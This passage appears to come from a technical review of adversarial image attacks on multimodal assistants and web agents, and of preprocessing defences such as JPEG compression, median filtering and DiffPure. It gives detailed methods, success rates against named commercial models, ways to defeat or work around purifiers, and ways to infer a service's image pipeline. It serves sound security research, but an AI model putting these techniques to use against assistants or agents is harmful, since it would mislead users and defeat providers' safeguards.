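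Jiang and Chen suggest that the difference comes from noise in the surrogate's own gradient. An ordinary model's gradient can change direction sharply when the image changes very slightly, and averaging over resized copies removes some of this noise. An adversarially trained model has a steadier gradient, so averaging has little noise to remove, but resizing still displaces the gradient. In their measurements, resizing displaced the gradient about equally for both ResNet-50 models. Averaging 20 resized copies cut the variance to 6% of its original level for the ordinary model but raised it to 138% for the adversarially trained one. The explanation is incomplete, because one adversarially trained model had gradients as noisy as an ordinary model's and still lost 6.6 points.

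When they also tested resizing and shifting separately, resizing lowered success by 9.7 points and shifting by 2.3 across their adversarially trained surrogates. This is awkward for an attacker targeting an assistant, because resizing is the step that the services document most clearly and so an obvious one to include in T.

The problem may not arise with the surrogates that attackers usually choose for assistants. Jiang and Chen measured how well a model's gradient keeps its direction when the image changes slightly, with 1 meaning no change in direction. An ordinary CLIP model scored 0.72 and ordinary classifiers scored 0.36 to 0.90, while the three adversarially trained models scored at least 0.98. Jiang and Chen turn input diversity off for models that score above 0.92, so their rule would leave it on for CLIP. They did not test the rule on attacks computed with CLIP.

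If the service resizes images, an attacker might benefit from random resizing even with an adversarially trained surrogate. The perturbation would transfer less well but might better survive the service's resizing. Jiang and Chen's experiments measured only the loss in transfer, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

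## What does crafting at several resolutions add?

Besides using random transformations, an attacker can prepare a perturbation for resizing by building a range of scales into the attack. Researchers use "multi-resolution" and similar terms for several different techniques. An attacker can construct δ by adding components at several resolutions, or choose the image size at which to compute δ, which need not match the size the target receives. Some attacks start with a coarse copy of the goal image and then sharpen it. An attack can also rescale the perturbed image at random during optimisation, as input diversity does. Only random rescaling directly imitates what a service may do to an upload. The other techniques indirectly affect whether the perturbation survives, by changing which patterns the optimiser finds.

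### Adding up components

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, write the perturbation as a sum:

δ = U₁P₁ + U₂P₂ + … + U₂₂₄P₂₂₄.

Pᵣ is an image of r × r pixels, and Uᵣ enlarges it to 224 × 224 by interpolation. P₁ shifts the colour of the whole picture, P₂ has four values per colour channel, and P₂₂₄ can change every pixel separately. The optimiser adjusts all 224 components at once. At each step it also adds random noise and shifts the picture by a few pixels, a simple form of EOT.

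P₂₂₄ alone can produce every δ that the sum can, but the sum changes how fast different patterns grow. Consider a 2 × 2 image whose perturbation consists of one shared value, added to all four pixels, and a separate value for each pixel. Suppose the gradient is 1 at every pixel, so the attack benefits from brightening the whole image. With a step size of η, each separate value rises by η. The shared value affects four pixels, so its gradient is 4 and it rises by 4η. Every pixel therefore rises by 5η.

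If the gradient is instead a checkerboard of 1 and −1, the four pixels' gradients cancel. The shared value's gradient is then zero, so each pixel changes by only η. The uniform pattern grows five times as fast as the checkerboard, even though both gradients have the same magnitude.

For the full sum, if g is the gradient for the pixels, the first step changes δ by

η (U₁U₁ᵀ + U₂U₂ᵀ + … + U₂₂₄U₂₂₄ᵀ) g,

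where Uᵣᵀ adds up the gradient over the pixels that each value of Pᵣ affects. A pattern that repeats ten times across the image needs at least 20 pixels per side, so 205 of the 224 components can help build it. Only the largest component can build a one-pixel checkerboard. The size of the advantage depends on the update rule. Fort and Lakshminarayanan take plain gradient steps, as in the example. If each value instead moved by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient, as in many attacks with a per-pixel budget, the uniform pattern would grow only twice as fast.

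In one of their images, the values in an r × r component are roughly proportional to 1/r, so those in the 2 × 2 component are about 64 times as large as those in the 128 × 128 one. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used the same sum to generate pictures from text and found that power fell with the square of spatial frequency, as in natural photographs. The earlier paper's main text also reports a natural distribution, although one of its captions describes the spectrum as close to white noise. These measurements come from pictures built from a blank image without a tight limit on pixel changes, so a perturbation limited to 16 might have a different mix of resolutions.

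A perturbation with more of its strength in broad patterns should lose less strength when a service shrinks the image. But neither paper tested this by resizing finished perturbations and comparing the multi-resolution sum with an ordinary attack.

Noise and shifts also matter. Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised an image to match a description of the University of Cambridge, adding one technique at a time. With only the 224 × 224 component, the result looked like noise. Adding random noise during optimisation gave a hint of structure, random shifts made some buildings recognisable, and the full set of components produced a clear picture. Fort and Whitaker likewise report that neither the components nor the random changes are enough alone. Both teams judged the pictures by eye and didn't measure how well a perturbation transfers.

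### Demonstrations on four assistants

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested their perturbations on GPT-4, Bing Copilot, Claude 3 and Gemini Advanced. They perturbed a photograph of a sea turtle toward the text "a cannon" and asked each assistant what it saw. With a perturbation budget of 20, all four still reported a turtle. At 30, GPT-4, Bing and Claude reported a cannon. Gemini did so only at 70, when it described a cannon being fired by a turtle in a red jacket.

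A second set of perturbations was meant to make models interpret a photograph of Stephen Hawking as a frame from Rick Astley's music video "Never Gonna Give You Up". GPT-4 named the video at perturbation budgets of 30, 40 and 70. At a budget of 30, Claude and Bing described a person singing into a microphone. Gemini refused to answer even about the original photograph, probably because it showed a face.

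The tests used the assistants' public websites, so the perturbations took effect despite whatever preprocessing those sites applied at the time. But two example photographs don't establish a success rate. Without a comparison with an ordinary perturbation of the same strength, they also don't show that the sum of components made the difference. Nor do they show that the method works at the budget of 16 used in most attacks on assistants, since the turtle perturbation failed everywhere at 20.

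The changes can also be plainly visible. A budget of 30 lets each pixel value move by 12% of its range, and a budget of 100 by 39%. The method tends to add recognisable features of the goal instead of noise. In another example, it altered the face in a painting of Isaac Newton until people recognised Albert Einstein. At the largest budgets, an assistant that reports "an artistic interpretation of a cannon" may be describing the picture correctly.

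### Optimising at a smaller size

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about image size in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They attacked agents that use shopping, classifieds and forum websites for a person. The attacker is a seller or forum user who can alter one image on the page, with a perturbation budget of 16. That image typically covers less than 5% of the screenshot.

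Their transferred attack uses four CLIP models to move the image's embedding toward a text such as "a white cellphone" and away from one that fits the original, such as "a black cellphone". They optimised the perturbation at 180 × 180 pixels, but three of the models take 224-pixel images and the fourth takes 336, so the models received an enlarged copy at every step.

An attack counted as successful if GPT-4V's caption for the altered image meant the same as the target text. This happened for 71% of the images when the goal concerned something visible, such as an object or its colour, and for 58% of all the images. Optimising at higher resolutions gave lower success. Success fell from 71% to 46% when the attack had no text to move the image away from, and to between 9% and 31% when it used only one of the four CLIP models.

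Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger image gives the optimiser more freedom to overfit to the CLIP models. A 180-pixel image has 97,200 values to adjust, about a third fewer than a 224-pixel one. This explanation doesn't apply to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's sum, which has about 11.3 million adjustable values and can still produce every possible 224-pixel perturbation. Both methods favour broader patterns, though. A 180-pixel perturbation can't contain the finest detail that a 224-pixel encoder can process. FRA-Attack's gradient filter, which weakens fine detail, also improved transfer without any added preprocessing.

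Wu and colleagues also varied the inference resolution, the size at which they showed the finished image to GPT-4V. This had little effect, and they conclude that the attack is robust to rescaling. The benefit of optimising at 180 pixels therefore seems to come mostly from better transfer.

The flat result may have another cause. If the service scaled every image's shortest side to 768 pixels, as OpenAI's older guide says when taken literally, the encoder would have received images of the same size whatever size the researchers sent. The test would then show that the perturbation survived being resized twice, but it would be weaker evidence about whether the encoder's input size matters.

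### Inside a screenshot

The attack was weaker when the altered image was part of a larger screenshot. An early version of the paper gives results for goals that only require the agent to misperceive something. When the model first captioned each image separately, the attack succeeded on 43% of these goals with GPT-4V and 34% with GPT-4o. When the model saw only the screenshot, the rates fell by about half, to 21% and 18%. The final version reports a similar drop for GPT-4o, from 19% with separate captions to 10% from the screenshot.

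To find out why, Wu and colleagues placed an altered image and three ordinary ones on a blank background and asked the model to pick the image that matched the attacker's text. They varied the size of the images and of the screenshot, and whether the model also received text with information about the original image:

| Image size / screenshot size | Success without text | Success with text |
|---|---|---|
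| 128 / 2048 pixels | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2048 pixels | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 pixels | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 pixels | 55% | 38% |

At either image size, the attack did better in the smaller screenshot, where the image took up more of the view. But relative size doesn't fully explain the results. With text, the attack succeeded more often with a 256-pixel image in the large screenshot than with a 128-pixel image in the small one, even though the larger image took up a smaller share of the width.

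Preprocessing may contribute to the difference. Under the rule OpenAI now gives for GPT-4o, the service would shrink a 2048-pixel square screenshot to 768 pixels, which would reduce a 128-pixel image inside it to 48 pixels. It would not shrink a 512-pixel screenshot. The larger screenshot could therefore weaken the attack both by damaging the perturbation and by making the altered image less prominent. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but it shows that testing an image by itself can overstate how well an attack works on an agent that reads whole screens.

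Wu and colleagues' strongest attack targets a public captioning model that some agents run on each image before passing the captions to the main model, so it doesn't depend on transfer. When the researchers showed images altered for this attack directly to GPT-4V, it captioned 95% of them accurately and never gave the attacker's caption.

### Sharpening the goal image

PRAF-Attack varies the resolution of the goal image while keeping the perturbation at full resolution, with a budget of 16. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) divide the attack's 300 optimisation steps into three equal stages. They shrink the goal image to 56 × 56 pixels for the first stage and to 112 × 112 for the second, each time enlarging it back to 224 × 224. The last stage uses the full 224-pixel image.

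Crafting at several resolutions is meant to match the broad content of the goal before its details, so that the optimiser doesn't settle on details that only the surrogates respond to. Both resizing steps use nearest-neighbour interpolation. In the first stage, this keeps one pixel in sixteen and turns each into a 4 × 4 block. Fine texture disappears, but the blocks have sharp edges, and some fine patterns can alias into coarser ones. Smoother interpolation worked less well in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the benefit can't simply come from removing high frequencies.

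The attack has two other new parts. It matches features from intermediate layers of the surrogates as well as their final embeddings, choosing layers whose gradients agree with the overall goal. Within those layers, it uses only the 60% of patches that already resemble the goal most closely. Wang and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested the attack on 100 image pairs and five models:

| Version | Average | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 |
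|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 81.4% | 69% | 76% | 76% |
| Without sharpening in stages | 77.6% | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| Without intermediate layers | 62.8% | 36% | 51% | 60% |
| Without patch selection | 76.2% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

Sharpening in stages helped on all five models, two of them open, but by only 3.8 percentage points on average. With 100 pairs, even the seven-point gain on Claude could be partly chance. The intermediate layers contributed much more than sharpening in stages.

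In the main experiment, which used 1,000 image pairs, PRAF-Attack outperformed seven other attacks on every closed model. The closest competitor was MPCAttack, which uses the same five surrogates. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the altered image's caption and the goal image's caption above 0.5.

| Model | PRAF-Attack | MPCAttack | Li and colleagues' attack |
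|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 87.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 38.3% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 72.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 67.1% | 44.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 72.4% | 52.7% |

PRAF-Attack's largest lead over MPCAttack was 22.5 points, on GPT-5.4. The staged goal image probably contributed little to that lead, since removing the stages lowered the success rate by only one point on that model. The success rates also depend heavily on the similarity threshold. When success required a similarity of 0.9, PRAF-Attack's rate fell to 20.6% on GPT-4o and 3.0% on GPT-5.4.

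The method works less well when the goal image contains dense text and the original has strong textures. Small text is unreadable at 56 pixels, so the first stage gives the optimiser little guidance.

### PRAF-Attack under input defences

Wang and colleagues tested finished images on four open models after JPEG compression and after DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. Average success rates were:

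| Attack | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| MPCAttack | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 77.6% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% |

PRAF-Attack had the highest success rate in each setting. Its developers attribute this to the staged goal image and the intermediate layers. But its lead over MPCAttack shrank from 6.8 percentage points to 2.3 under JPEG compression. MPCAttack kept 83% of its original success rate, even though it uses neither technique, while PRAF-Attack kept 79%. Under DiffPure, the two kept similar shares, 46% and 48%.

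The surrogates may explain more of the resilience. PRAF-Attack and MPCAttack both add two other kinds of image encoder to the three CLIP models in Li and colleagues' attack. Without any defence, giving that attack all five surrogates raised its average success on the same open models from 61% to 70%. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the defence tests with matched surrogates or without the staged goal image, so the cause of the resilience remains uncertain.

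M-Attack-V2 lost 19 points under JPEG compression here, but in the FRA-Attack tests on closed models, compression at quality 75 made no clear difference to its results. The two sets of tests used different models and may have used different quality settings.

PRAF-Attack doesn't model how the target resizes an upload. Its stages change the goal image, while the perturbed image stays the same size except for the random crops the method adopts from Li and colleagues. The defence tests don't include resizing either. Many perturbations work on closed models after each service's own preprocessing, but the results don't show that sharpening the goal image helped them survive it.

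### Rescaling one perturbation

An attacker can also compute a perturbation at one size and rescale it for different models. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Transfer Attacks* with a universal perturbation, a single δ added to every image. They optimised it at 224 × 224 pixels with a budget of 12, using up to 64 CLIP encoders, then enlarged it to 364 pixels for BLIP-2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4.

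Because resizing is a weighted sum, the test resembles a service that enlarges a small upload, except that the picture itself keeps its finer detail. The attack was untargeted, and Huang and colleagues measured success as the percentage by which it lowered a standard caption-quality score:

| Model | Input size | Reduction in caption score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 224 pixels | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 224 pixels | 29.6% |
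| BLIP-2 | 364 pixels | 64.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 448 pixels | 28.6% |

The perturbation still had an effect after enlargement. The effect was weaker on MiniGPT-4 than on BLIP-2, which uses the same image encoder, but the larger input size may not be the reason. Results for OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 differ by 24 points, even though those two models also share an encoder and have the same input size. Huang and colleagues didn't test several sizes on one model, so their results don't show how much enlarging the perturbation weakened it.

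## Can a provider rely on preprocessing as a defence?

Services resize and convert uploads to limit costs and handle different file types. If this damages a perturbation, the protection is accidental, and a provider might lose it by raising a size limit so that its model can read smaller text. A provider can also add a transformation specifically to remove perturbations, such as a blur or a neural network that redraws the image. When researchers test a closed assistant with "no defence", the service's ordinary preprocessing still applies, so their results with defences show what a provider might gain by adding a defence to that preprocessing.

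### Two defences from 2018

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018), Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed transforming every image before classifying it. Their methods included JPEG compression, random cropping with rescaling, and total variation minimisation, which looks for a similar image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. In the same year, Cihang Xie, who also led the work on input diversity, and his team proposed random resizing and padding. Both defences looked effective at first, but Guo and colleagues tested theirs only against attackers who didn't know about it, while Xie's team also tested against attackers who took the defence into account.

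Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then reduced the accuracy of both defended classifiers to zero. Their attacker had the network's weights and knew how the defence worked, but not which random choices it would make. They studied nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven worked by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. These seven made perturbations that fool the classifier harder to find but did not eliminate them. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

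One of the nine defences, PixelDefend, was an early purifier. It used an image-generating model to make each input look more typical. The attack used BPDA, which approximates the purifier only when computing the gradient, and reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. When the approximation also replaced the purifier in the forward pass, the attack didn't work at all.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that the randomness in the two 2018 defences did little to hinder attackers. The original attacks averaged 30 random draws at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations per image. With only one draw per step, an attack succeeded on 99% of images against Guo and colleagues' defence after 1,000 computations, and on every image against random resizing and padding after 200. Taking many small steps averages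 out the randomness, much as EOT does deliberately.

### Protecting the resizing step

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020) examined image-scaling attacks, which hide a second picture that appears when software shrinks the image. The paper proposed filtering the image before shrinking it, by replacing pixels with either the median of their neighbourhood or a randomly chosen neighbour.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) tested both filters and three detectors against an attacker who hides a perturbation instead of a whole picture. Only the random filter stopped the attacker from exploiting the resizing step.

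The median filter works well against a hidden picture because changing a median by a large amount requires large changes to several pixels. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels have the values 101 to 109, with a median of 105. To raise the median to 200, the attacker has to change five pixels by more than 90 each. But a perturbation needs only small changes, such as raising the median to 107, and for that the attacker only has to change 105 and 106 to 107.

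The attack in this experiment queried a classifier up to 20,000 times per image and had a limit on the total size of the change. It succeeded on 53% of images that were already 224 pixels wide, and on 90% of 672-pixel images that the system shrank to 224. The median filter lowered the 90% to 67%, so it reduced the attacker's advantage from resizing but didn't remove it.

The random filter removed the advantage because, averaged over its random choices, every original pixel counts equally toward the resized one, so the attacker has no small group of influential pixels in which to hide changes. This protects the resizing step but doesn't make the classifier harder to fool. Gao and colleagues also note that the advantage doesn't apply under a per-pixel budget, which most transferred attacks on assistants use.

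### Defences tested on vision-language models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tests its own attack, IAU-FOA, and two earlier ones on six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three attacks used five surrogates and a budget of 16. The table gives average success rates on 100 image pairs per model:

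| Added defence | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| 4 bits per colour channel | 77.8% | 60.5% | 50.8% |
| Total variation minimisation | 73.7% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 38.2% | 29.7% |

ComDefend is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the image, and DISCO is another learned purifier. Neither did much better than the median filter. As in the FRA-Attack tests, smoothing weakened the attacks more than JPEG did. The three strongest defences roughly halved the success rates of the two earlier attacks, but IAU-FOA still succeeded more than half the time against each of them.

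Defences can look much stronger against a weaker attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, used a budget of 8 and a single CLIP surrogate for their tests on open models. The table gives the share of images for which the model gave the attacker's chosen description:

| Model | No defence | 4 bits per channel | JPEG, quality 75 | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 56.0% | 27.2% |
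| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 18.5% |
| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

JPEG compression lowered this attack's success rate by 12 percentage points on UniDiffuser and 67 on BLIP-2, so a provider can't assume that a defence will work as well on its own model as on another. The smaller perturbation budget may explain much of the difference between these results and those on commercial models, but the surrogate and target models also differed.

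DiffPure, the purifier that also roughly halved PRAF-Attack's success rate, was the strongest defence in these tests. It was better at preventing the particular answer the attacker wanted than at preventing wrong answers in general. On LLaVA, 37% of the purified images still counted as successes for an untargeted attack, though the purifier itself may have caused some of these errors.

In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker tries to change a model's answer to one question about an image. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 83% to 22% on BLIP-2 and from 52% to 10% on LLaVA-NeXT. DiffPure reduced it to 7% on both models.

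None of these three studies describes an attacker who included the defence in the optimisation, although two of them label their tests "defense-aware". The results therefore show how well the defences work against attackers who ignore them. An attacker who expected a particular public purifier could place it in front of the surrogates and optimise through it. The attacks on the 2018 defences suggest that this could restore much of the attack's lost success, but those attackers had the target's weights. A transfer attacker would also need the perturbation to work on an unknown model, and these tests don't show how much adapting to the defence would help.

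Attackers would find DiffPure harder to adapt to than JPEG. It is random and takes a lot of computation, and Gao and colleagues say that fully understanding its robustness would take substantial effort. But a learned purifier is also a neural network that an attacker can target. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found cases in which a learned defence left attacked images with more unwanted noise than they had before.

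Some developers of these defences are cautious about them too. *Shield* (2018), which uses JPEG compression as a defence, warns that compression isn't a panacea and recommends combining it with other defences.

### The cost to ordinary users

A defence that alters every upload can also change the model's answers about harmless images, especially those with small text. For example, a 3 × 3 median filter erases a vertical black stroke one pixel wide on a white background, because at most three of the nine pixels in any window are black. A stroke two pixels wide survives, because a window centred on it contains six black pixels. A filter that barely affects a large photograph could therefore make a screenshot or a scanned form unreadable.

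Cao and colleagues provide a partial measure of the cost. For each attacked image, they also asked a question unrelated to the attack, which every open model had answered correctly on the clean image. With their most precise attack, accuracy on these questions was:

| Model | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 85% | 65% | 91% |
| InstructBLIP | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 74% | 69% | 75% |
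| LLaVA | 77% | 83% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 83% | 90% | 89% |

Where accuracy rose, the defence apparently prevented more errors than it caused. JPEG compression lowered accuracy on two models. On BLIP-2, accuracy after compression was 64% to 65% for all three attacks tested, which suggests that compression itself caused many of the errors. Even after DiffPure, the models got 9% to 25% of the questions wrong. The remaining perturbation may have caused some of these errors, so the figures don't measure how many errors DiffPure would cause on unattacked images. The questions were also about things like objects and their properties and positions, which require less fine detail than reading a document.

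In the MissClick experiments, JPEG compression lowered both models' clicking accuracy on clean images by up to 5 points. For a service with many users, even a small loss could mean many more mistakes on harmless images.

Defences also add delay. JPEG compression and median filtering need little computation, but DiffPure has to run an image-generating model before the assistant can start reading the picture. Random defences need much more computation if the service combines several predictions to get a stable answer. Gao and colleagues combined 500 predictions per image, and even ten would mean processing each image ten times. The studies of attacks on vision-language models report how long it takes to create a perturbation, but not how much delay a defence would add for users.

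### What randomness adds

Random preprocessing prevents an attacker from knowing exactly which pixels the model will receive and makes the pipeline harder to infer from the model's answers. But the attacker may have few possibilities to consider. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which concerns files rather than images, argues that attackers can approximate common preprocessing choices because there are so few of them.

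Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested three randomised defences, including Guo and colleagues' random cropping. The defences helped against attackers who didn't know about them, but fully informed attackers defeated all three. More randomness forced the informed attackers to use more steps or larger perturbations. The extra steps are a minor obstacle for someone who prepares images offline, but a larger perturbation may be visible.

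Randomness also tends to lose its protective effect as the model learns to cope with it. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier whose inputs are single numbers. One class is centred on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift each input by 0.5, their formulas give:

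| Version | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

With the random shift, the classifier gets fewer inputs right than it would with no defence, whether or not it is under attack. The shift does appear to help by the usual measure of robustness, shown in the last column. Retraining and voting restore the classifier's accuracy and remove this apparent gain.

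Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image classifiers that apply up to six random transformations. Retraining on transformed images raised accuracy on ordinary images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. These attackers had full access to the model. However, Gao and colleagues say that random defences make attacks harder for someone who knows little about the transformations and can make few queries, which is closer to the situation of someone attacking a closed assistant.

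Such a person can still upload many images. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 10%, an attacker who can make 22 attempts still has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At 3.8%, the rate for SGHA-Attack on LLaVA-NeXT after DiffPure, 18 attempts give a 50% chance. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since some images may fail every time, but the attacker can switch to others.

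Random preprocessing can even help an attacker who tries repeatedly. With fixed preprocessing, the encoder receives the same pixels each time the attacker uploads a file, so a perturbation destroyed on the first upload will be destroyed on every later one. With random preprocessing, the same file may succeed on a later upload. This matters most when the attacker can see the answers and needs only one success, as when someone tries to make an assistant comply with a forbidden request. A seller who posts one altered product photo can't control how often a particular shopper's assistant processes it, so cutting the success rate from 73% to 4% would be a substantial improvement for that shopper.

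## How much does knowing the target's pipeline help?

An attacker who knows how a service processes uploads can include those exact steps in the optimisation, instead of averaging over guesses as EOT does. This can make attacks that query an image classifier several times more efficient. For transferred perturbations on closed assistants, the main direct test found gains of 8 and 5 percentage points, though its design leaves some doubt about what caused them.

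### Changes that have no effect

Sitawarin and colleagues studied attackers who see only the label a classifier gives each upload. The attacker starts from an image that gets a wrong label and moves it toward the original photograph, keeping the label wrong. To choose each step, the attacker uploads many noisy versions and checks which ones change the label. Preprocessing wastes some of these uploads because it removes some or all of the noise before the classifier receives the image.

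Suppose a service shrinks a 1024-pixel image to 224 pixels with nearest-neighbour interpolation. It copies about one pixel in 21 and ignores the rest, but an attacker who doesn't know this changes them all. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the total change by its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the useless ones count too. If an attack changes every pixel by a similar amount, the total should exceed the useful part by a factor of

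√(1024² / 224²) = 1024 / 224 ≈ 4.57.

They make this calculation for cropping, and it fits their resizing results closely as well. The table gives average distances for an untargeted attack called HopSkipJump, with and without knowledge of the resizing step:

| Upload width | Without knowledge | With knowledge | Ratio | Width ÷ 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 512 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
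| 1024 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.46 | 4.57 |

The sevenfold loss mentioned earlier is an upper figure. The rise from 3.7 to 28.5 matches the results for nearest-neighbour resizing with the attack's default settings. Tuning those settings lowers 28.5 to 16.5. With bilinear interpolation, even the tuned attack needed 25.5, about seven times the 3.6 it needed without preprocessing.

### Working around the preprocessor

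An attacker who knows the resizing step can avoid its effects. They shrink the photograph to 224 pixels and attack the small version, which the service does not resize because it is already the right size. They then calculate the smallest change to the large photograph that makes it shrink to the attacked version. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, this means changing only the pixels that the service copies.

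For bilinear interpolation, the same method lowered the distance from 25.5 to 6.0, still well above 3.6. Blending makes each new pixel harder to change. If a new pixel blends four old ones equally, the attacker has to raise all four by 8 to raise the new one by 8, which doubles the Euclidean distance compared with raising a single old pixel by 8.

Rounding steps such as JPEG need a different method. The attacker processes the noisy versions before uploading them, so that each query tests a change that survives, and also uses a differentiable approximation of the preprocessor. At JPEG quality 60, this reduced the distance from 9.2 to 1.5, which is less than the attack needed with no preprocessing, probably because rounding can turn a very small change into a full quantisation step. But knowing the pipeline made almost no difference to targeted attacks at JPEG quality 100, and against one learned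 compression method it lowered a targeted attack's distance only from 78.6 to 75.8.

More queries didn't make up for not knowing the preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues tried up to 50,000 queries per image, but the attacks levelled off after about 10,000, and those designed without knowledge of the preprocessor never did as well as those designed with it.

Much of this advantage wouldn't carry over to transferred perturbations, because an attacker who computes δ on surrogates doesn't query the target, and under a per-pixel limit, changing ignored pixels doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Resizing may still weaken the changes to those other pixels, but these experiments don't measure that loss.

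### Identifying the preprocessor from labels

Sitawarin and colleagues identify an unknown preprocessor by guessing and checking. They first use about 40 queries to find two images that get different labels even though they differ by only one level in a single pixel value. Almost any further disturbance causes both images to get the same label.

To test a guess, they change both images in a way that the guessed preprocessor would erase. For example, if the guess is a crop to the central 224 pixels, they change only pixels near the border. If the service uses that crop, the classifier receives the same pixels as before and both labels stay the same. Otherwise, the changes reach the classifier and probably alter at least one label.

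They tested this on classifiers hosted on Hugging Face, where they could check most answers against published settings. They needed an average of 49 queries to identify a common resizing step, 52 for a central crop and 70 for a JPEG quality between 50 and 100. Identifying a resize to an arbitrary size between 200 and 800 pixels took 632 queries.

The method would be hard to use on an assistant. It depends on a label that flips when one pixel value changes by one level, but an assistant answers in free text, which may vary between identical requests.

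### What counting errors reveal

Hu and colleagues instead look for regular patterns in an assistant's mistakes. They show it a square grid of coloured cells and ask how many cells each side has. People can answer at a glance, but the models they tested were much less accurate at certain cell sizes.

Suppose an encoder uses 14-pixel patches. If the cells are 28 pixels wide, every patch lies inside a single cell and has one colour. If they are 30 pixels wide, many patches contain part of a border between cells. Hu and colleagues argue that models rely on borders inside patches to count cells, so accuracy should dip whenever the cell width is a multiple of the patch width. A model could in principle still find the borders by comparing the colours of neighbouring patches, but the dips suggest models do this badly.

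On 6 × 6 grids, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 did worst with cells of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which implies 14-pixel patches. GPT-4.1-mini did worst at 32, 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which implies 16-pixel patches. The method also gave plausible periods for two open Qwen models, whose patch sizes are public.

Regular dips also imply a dynamic pipeline, because a fixed one would hide them. If a service scales every upload to 512 × 512 pixels, the cells of a 6 × 6 grid always end up about 85 pixels wide, whatever their original width. GPT-4o showed no regular dips on plain grids. Hu and colleagues then placed the grid in the top-left corner of a larger blank canvas, so that its cells could vary in width relative to the whole image. If a service scales a canvas of width L to width S and cuts it into patches of width P, accuracy should dip at multiples of

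T = PL/S.

GPT-4o's dips had periods of 14, 15, 16 and 17 pixels on canvases of 448, 480, 512 and 544 pixels, respectively. Each result implies that the scaled image is 32 patches wide. It could equally be 512 pixels wide with 16-pixel patches or 448 pixels wide with 14-pixel patches.

To decide between the sizes, they resized test images to each candidate before uploading them. If the service scales every image to 512 pixels, resizing to 512 first should seldom change the answer, whereas resizing to another size adds a round of interpolation. They compared 512 with 448 on 1,200 images. Only the 512-pixel version got the same answer as the original image in 320 cases, and only the 448-pixel version did in 109. On the rest, either both versions did or neither did. The 512-pixel version also did better than versions at 480 and 544 pixels.

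Some of the periods are uncertain. On the 448-pixel canvas, a period of 21 fitted at least as well as 14, and the evidence for a period of 17 on the 544-pixel canvas was weaker than for the others. The steady rise in period with canvas width is more convincing than any one result.

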